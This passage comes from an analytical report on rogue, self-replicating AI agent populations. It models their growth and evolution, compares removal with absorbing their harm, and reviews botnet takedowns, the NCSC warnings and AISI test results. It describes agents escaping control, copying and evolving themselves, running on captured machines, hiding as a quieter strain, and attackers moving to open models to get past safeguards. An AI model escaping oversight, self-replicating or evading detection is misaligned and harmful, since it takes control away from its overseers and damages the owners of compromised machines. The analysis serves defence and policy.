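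The objection seems stronger than the reply for now, at least on what drives growth. A small rogue population would probably become more capable mainly by adopting other people's models, and its size would depend on how long defenders take to respond after those models are released. Whether its own work on improving itself could later become the main driver depends on x and y, which nobody has measured.

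### Selection among different agents

A population can also become more capable without any agent doing research. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will act on AI agents if they vary, later agents resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. He mainly discusses agents that companies and armies deploy, but the same conditions could hold in a rogue population. He adds that the number of generations matters more than the time they take, and that many AI generations could pass within minutes. Each generation would take much longer for rogue agents that have to set up a large model on every new machine.

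Refusals show how selection could work. In the third round of the Palisade tests, refusals cut the share of runs that produced a working copy from about 6% to 1.4%. Suppose one agent in a thousand carried instructions that never led to a refusal and passed them on unchanged. It would leave about 4.5 times as many copies as the average agent without them, and agents with its instructions would be in the majority after five generations, even if none of them understood why the instructions worked.

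*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) explains the biologist R. A. Fisher's classic result on how fast this process works. If offspring are exact copies, average reproductive success rises each generation by the variance in success divided by the average. Suppose half of the agents leave 1.0 successors each and half leave 1.4. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 0.04, so the next generation's average is about 1.23. The average keeps rising until only the agents that leave 1.4 successors remain, at which point the variance is zero and improvement stops.

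Selection among existing variants therefore raises the stable level, but it can't keep raising it unless new variants keep appearing, and exact copying doesn't produce any. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that AI systems that copy their own weights can replicate but can't evolve for this reason.

Hintze then tested models that copy themselves imperfectly. Each tiny model produced a text containing the code to train its successor, which learned to produce the same text. Errors in the text acted as mutations. In a population of 100, the share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, mostly because of two mutations that improved training. Selection can make a language model better at copying itself, at least when the model has about 27,000 parameters and does almost nothing except copy itself.

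The results also show how selection can fail. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to train a model, rather than by how many working offspring they left. A variant that hardly trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in one generation. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

A third experiment is closer to how a rogue agent would copy itself, because each model passed on its weights with small random changes. Hintze evolved 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Their average accuracy on a simple game rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because the changes broke the copying process faster than selection could remove the damage. Twelve other populations survived by disabling mutation, so they copied themselves perfectly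 and stopped evolving.

Training a successor on text its parent generates avoids random damage to the weights but loses knowledge. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After about two days on a data-centre chip, the successor had recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Building a large population of such copies would be slow and expensive, and the copies would be less capable than the original.

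Rogue agents could vary their instructions, tools or notes instead of their weights, which are harder to change. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts on existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later agents inherit what earlier ones learned. Zhou and Freeman's agents improved in the Lamarckian way, since their successors could read their notes. This is faster than waiting for a lucky error, and a larger population would produce more notes and try more variants, so it would raise y.

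Inheriting changes doesn't guarantee improvement either. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors and finds that their reproductive success need not rise over time and can fall towards zero. It converges on the highest reachable level if success has an upper bound and every system has at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a line of descendants identical to itself. Rogue agents might meet the condition about identical descendants if they kept exact copies of their best versions while experimenting with others.

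Hintze identifies a promising combination that nobody appears to have tested, in which agents copy their weights exactly, then train each copy further on a collection of data that the copy inherits and changes. Each copy would require one short training run, but it would start with everything its parent knew, and selection would have new variants to act on.

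## Does a tolerable level require active removal?

Rogue agents could stay at a tolerable level without active removal, but only if other factors keep their numbers low and nothing raises them later. Ordinary defences might help keep the numbers low, depending on which quantity each defence changes.

| Measure | What it changes | Effect on the stable level |
|---|---|---|
| Patching vulnerable machines | Lowers b and K | Lowers it |
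| Shutting down agents | Raises m | Lowers it |
| Cutting off payments | Lowers b and K, raises m | Lowers it, for agents that pay their way |
| Backups and faster recovery | Lower the harm each agent does | None |
| Insurance | Limits what each victim loses by sharing the cost | None |

An agent whose payments are cut off can't rent a machine for a successor, and it loses its own machine when the rent is due. Cutting off payments doesn't affect agents that steal their computing power.

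Patching is more effective than it looks because it lowers both K and b. In the earlier example with a million machines, b was 0.30 a day, m was 0.10 and the population settled at 667,000. If owners made half of the machines immune, K would halve, and so would b, because half of the attempts that used to succeed would fail. The population would then settle at 167,000, compared with 333,000 if m doubled instead. If owners protected more than two thirds of the machines, R0 would fall below one and the population would die out, even if nobody shut agents down any faster than before. Epidemiologists use the same formula for this threshold, 1 − 1/R0, to work out what share of people to vaccinate.

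So a low level doesn't strictly require more removal. But the calculation assumes that a protected machine stays protected, which a single patch can't guarantee. The share of machines that must be protected also rises with R0, reaching 95% at an R0 of 20.

Absorption can also affect the population indirectly. A company with good backups has less reason to pay a ransom, so agents that depend on ransoms lose income. Insurance that covers ransoms has the opposite effect.

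### When absorbing the harm is enough

Suppose each of the 667,000 agents causes $10 of damage a day, or about $2.4 billion a year in total. If backups and spending limits prevented 90% of that damage, about $240 million a year would remain. A society that could tolerate that loss would have little reason to actively remove the agents, as long as neither their number nor the damage each one could do increased.

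A 90% reduction in damage doesn't last if the population keeps growing. If the population grew by 5% a month, there would be ten times as many agents after four years, and damage would be back at $2.4 billion. Defenders could improve their backups again, but preventing 90% of the remaining damage is usually harder than preventing the first 90%. Absorption is therefore enough only if the other forces hold the population steady at a tolerable level.

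### Removal when agents improve themselves

The toy model of self-improvement is dA/dt = s + gA^L − δA, where A is capability and s is outside progress. If L is 2, g is 0.1 and δ is 1, capability has no stable level once s exceeds 2.5. At s = 3, for example, it rises from any starting point.

Removal can restore a stable level because fewer agents do less research. If the population grows with the square of capability and research grows in proportion to the population, g is proportional to the number of agents that a given capability can support. Halving that number halves g to 0.05. Capability then stops changing when

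3 + 0.05A² = A

which happens at 3.68, a stable level, and at 16.3, a tipping point. If capability is below 16.3 when removal starts, it returns to 3.68. If it is already above 16.3, the same effort fails.

The time available may be short. If capability is 4 when s rises to 3, and time is measured in months, capability reaches 8 after six months and passes 16.3 after eight. The real deadline would probably be later because, as Ord showed, equations of this kind exaggerate the speed of the final acceleration. The table compares the smallest lasting cut in the population that would still reverse the growth with the number of agents that the same capability would otherwise support.

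| Capability when removal starts | Smallest cut that reverses the growth |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | 17% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 50 | 81% |
| 100 | 90% |

A single purge wouldn't be enough. As long as s stayed at 3, capability would start to rise again whenever defenders let the population recover.

Faster defence or slower outside progress could also restore a stable level in this model. If defenders patched and learned fast enough to raise δ by 18%, capability would also settle at 3.68. But the tipping point would then be 8.2 instead of 16.3, which leaves less room for a surprise such as a leaked model. Slower outside progress would work if s fell below 2.5 early enough. Absorption changes none of these quantities. The population would grow tenfold in less than eight months, cancelling out a 90% cut in the harm per agent.

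### What takedowns of criminal networks have achieved

In November 2008 two network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled six major botnets from its servers. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, found that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some companies counted only the spam that had got past their first filters. The hijacked computers remained infected, and they started sending spam again when McColo got a connection back for a few hours.

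Spam began to rise after two weeks and returned to its old volume after four months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). If it recovered at a steady pace, the McColo shutdown prevented about five weeks' worth of spam. eWeek quoted a member of Google's security team who thought spammers were changing their methods to avoid another such takedown. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* reports that when another hosting company, Intercage, closed two months before McColo, spam dipped but recovered within three days as others took over its business.

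Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware, lasted longer without its controllers. Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021 and used them to send infected computers an update that deleted Emotet in April. It returned in November through computers already infected by Trickbot, another botnet.

The largest current effort is Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions against malware that gives other criminals their first access to a computer. Its opening phase in May 2024 led to four arrests and took down more than 100 servers, according to Fortune (2024). Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* reports that a year later, police went after variants and successor groups that had appeared since. Trickbot was one of the targets. That phase took down about 300 servers, according to Riehle (2025) in *Operation ENDGAME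 Targets Initial Access Malware*.

Police carried out two more rounds in 2026. In June they took down 326 servers and recovered 27 million sets of stolen data (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). They also cleaned nearly 15,000 hacked websites (Hackread, *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure*, 2026) and froze more than €41 million in cryptocurrency (Witts, *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials*, 2026). In November they seized 235 more servers (Zorz, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, 2026).

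One target of the November round was StealC, a program that steals passwords (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Eurojust had listed StealC among the malware "neutralised" in June. The June action evidently didn't eliminate it, though its return to the list within five months doesn't prove that it had fully recovered. The counts of seized servers and recovered passwords don't show whether the overall level of infection has fallen, because they don't measure how many computers are still infected.

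Spam recovered after McColo, Emotet came back, and the long-term effect of Endgame is unclear. The logistic model predicts such recoveries after a purge that leaves b, m and K unchanged. They suggest that removal has to be continuous, but they don't show that it is useless, since levels might have been higher without it.

Rogue agents differ from these networks in ways that could help or hurt defenders. McColo was a single point of failure, and agents that act independently might not have one. The police would have no human owners to arrest, and any surviving agents could rebuild the population by themselves. They might also rebuild it faster, since the million-machine population needed only about two weeks to recover from losing half its members.

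Removal was comparatively easy in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI could, as a last resort, have cut the power to its own machines, as FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Ortutay that nobody could unplug an agent running on outside hardware that it paid for, or on hardware whose owner didn't know it was there.

### Amodei's warning about a persistent botnet

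Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that the level could become intolerable soon. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, he warned that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. He thought it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

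This is a forecast of a high level that keeps rising, which isn't quite the same as runaway growth. Amodei attributes the later increase to more powerful AI in general (s in the toy model), not to research by the swarm itself. He wants developers to improve their models more slowly, and as a first step he committed Anthropic to giving outside safety evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Slower progress would lower s, but it wouldn't remove agents that had already escaped.

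Security experts quoted in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagreed about the danger. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality. Others thought the danger was already real. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of Doppel, said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact.

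A rogue AI population could become intolerable long before it held the entire internet. So although the sceptics seem right to question the word "entire", for which Amodei offered few specifics, their objection doesn't show that the level would be acceptable.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argued that the need for a model and computing power can limit the size of a swarm of AI agents, calling it "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run. The provider of a commercial model can cut off agents that use it, and agents that use an open model still have to pay for computing.

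Providers can cut off agents that pay for computing, but Guan and colleagues' worm came to run its model on captured machines. Cutting off access to commercial models also has limited effect. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that, in a number of cases, attackers had switched to open models after meeting Claude's safeguards. Where a provider can stop an agent by closing its account, doing so is active removal.

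### Is ordinary security enough?

Many security specialists think that organisations mainly need to do what they should have been doing already. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) officially supported this view on 24 November 2026. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, their attacks produced a lot of activity that defenders could detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

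These attacks had human operators, so they provide little evidence about rogue populations, but they show how easily agents can break into real organisations. In one case Johnson describes, an attacker gave an agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent found and exploited a weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

Attacks might even make the internet safer over time. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes fires dangerous. In the logistic model, the carrying capacity K would fall as owners repaired or retired the machines that attackers exploit. The Mozi botnet is a reason for caution, because people seem to have kept connecting old, vulnerable devices to the internet.

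Owners may also fail to prevent what is preventable. Most of the weaknesses in the NCSC's assessment already had a fix that organisations could have applied sooner. A defence that works wherever people apply it can still leave hundreds of thousands of machines exposed, and a rogue population would run on those machines.

The NCSC was less reassuring about the future, warning that the attacks may become harder to detect if new tools are built for stealth (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet reliable enough.

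A week later the NCSC went further with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), prompted by new test results from the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had tested three models on a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, without human help, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

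KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, and it expected open models to reach a similar level during 2027.

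It still recommended ordinary security, only much faster, with organisations taking unnecessary systems off the internet, patching the rest within hours instead of days, and watching continuously for intruders. An organisation that finds and removes an intruder raises m, so even the ordinary-security view relies on a good deal of active removal. There is still disagreement about who, if anyone, should remove agents from machines whose owners aren't watching.

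### What removal costs

The most obvious drawback is that removal may never end. Suppose defenders in the million-machine example raise m from 0.10 to 0.25 and hold it there. The population settles at 167,000, and they have to shut down about 25,000 agents a day indefinitely. If they raise m to 0.35 instead, they start with about 167,000 shutdowns a day, but the number falls as the population dies out. Elimination takes about 1.3 million shutdowns in total, and the weaker policy would exceed that within two months. Shutdowns are only a rough measure of effort, since the last agents are probably the hardest to find. Still, if elimination is possible, holding the population at a lower level may take more work than eliminating it.

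Defenders will also make mistakes, and more of them per agent found when agents are rare. A test might detect 99% of rogue agents and wrongly flag one clean machine in a thousand. On a billion machines with 10,000 agents among them, it would find 9,900 agents and flag about a million clean machines, or roughly 100 mistakes per agent found. With 667,000 agents, it would make about 1.5 mistakes per agent found. In the feedback model, removal is most effective early, but that is also when defenders are most likely to shut down a hospital's server or a company's authorised agent by mistake. They could reduce the errors by investigating each machine before acting, but that would slow removal.

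Finding agents on private machines is intrusive too, because someone has to inspect network traffic or the machines themselves without knowing which ones are infected. The police who removed the Emotet malware changed software on computers whose owners hadn't asked them to. Most of those owners were probably glad, but a permanent power to alter people's computers would need stricter limits than a single operation. Identity checks on everyone who rents computing power would be less intrusive, though they would burden many lawful customers.

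Passive defences such as patching can also cause disruption. Johnson reports that outages in the United States in November appeared to result partly from widespread patching of weaknesses that AI had found.

Removal may also teach agents to hide, or leave behind those that already do. Suppose a quiet strain works more slowly than a noisy one, adding 0.20 agents a day per existing agent instead of the usual 0.30. If nobody hunts them and both strains lose 10% of their agents a day, the noisy strain outcompetes the quiet one for machines. If investigators raise the daily loss rate to 35% for noisy agents but only 12% for quiet ones, the noisy strain dies out and the quiet one settles at 400,000. Removal has then reduced the total population by 40%, but an observer who counted only noisy agents would think it had eliminated them all.

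Something similar may have happened after the McColo shutdown. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that a British internet provider went from rejecting up to 900,000 emails a day because they were sent to addresses that didn't exist to rejecting only about 50,000. Blacklists of known senders also caught a smaller share of the spam. The senders stopped by the shutdown were mostly easy to recognise, so the remaining spam was harder to filter by these methods.

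### Signs that a stable level is failing

Defenders would first need an estimate of the population that includes agents they haven't found. Ecologists estimate animal populations by making two separate catches and counting how many animals appear in both. Suppose one team of investigators finds 400 rogue agents and a second team, working independently, finds 300, of which 60 are also on the first team's list. The first team found 20% of the agents on the second team's list, which suggests that it found about 20% of the whole population, or 400 out of 2,000. If some agents are much better at hiding than others, both teams will miss them and the true number will be higher.

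A steady population isn't reassuring if defenders have to work harder to keep it steady. In the million-machine example, a removal rate m of 0.20 a day holds the population at 333,000. If better agents raised b from 0.30 to 0.45, defenders would have to raise m to 0.30 to keep the population at that level, and daily losses would rise from 67,000 to 100,000. Officials should publish the removal rate alongside the population, and say how many agents fail on their own.

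Investigators who know m can also estimate b from how quickly the population recovers after a purge, because the recovery rate depends on b − m. Faster recoveries after successive purges would suggest that agents are getting better at spreading, even if each purge removes as many of them as the last.

The feedback model showed that slower recovery in capability is the worrying sign. Investigators could look for it by measuring how quickly the agents' success rate recovers after defenders close an important weakness. This is different from recovery in numbers after a purge, which can get faster during the same period.

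It would also be worrying if more exposed machines and better open models could not fully explain the population's growth. To detect that, researchers would have to track the number of exposed machines and test how well each new open model replicates. The unexplained growth might come from the agents' own improvements, although weaker defences could have the same effect.

Some warning signs could appear before there is any population to count. One is that the time agents need to exploit a weakness falls faster than the time defenders take to install a patch after it is published. The agents' advantage would then grow with every new weakness. Another is the first open model to break into AISI's hardest test network. Anyone could then run a model with that ability on machines that no AI company controls, and defenders would have to assume that escaped agents could do the same.
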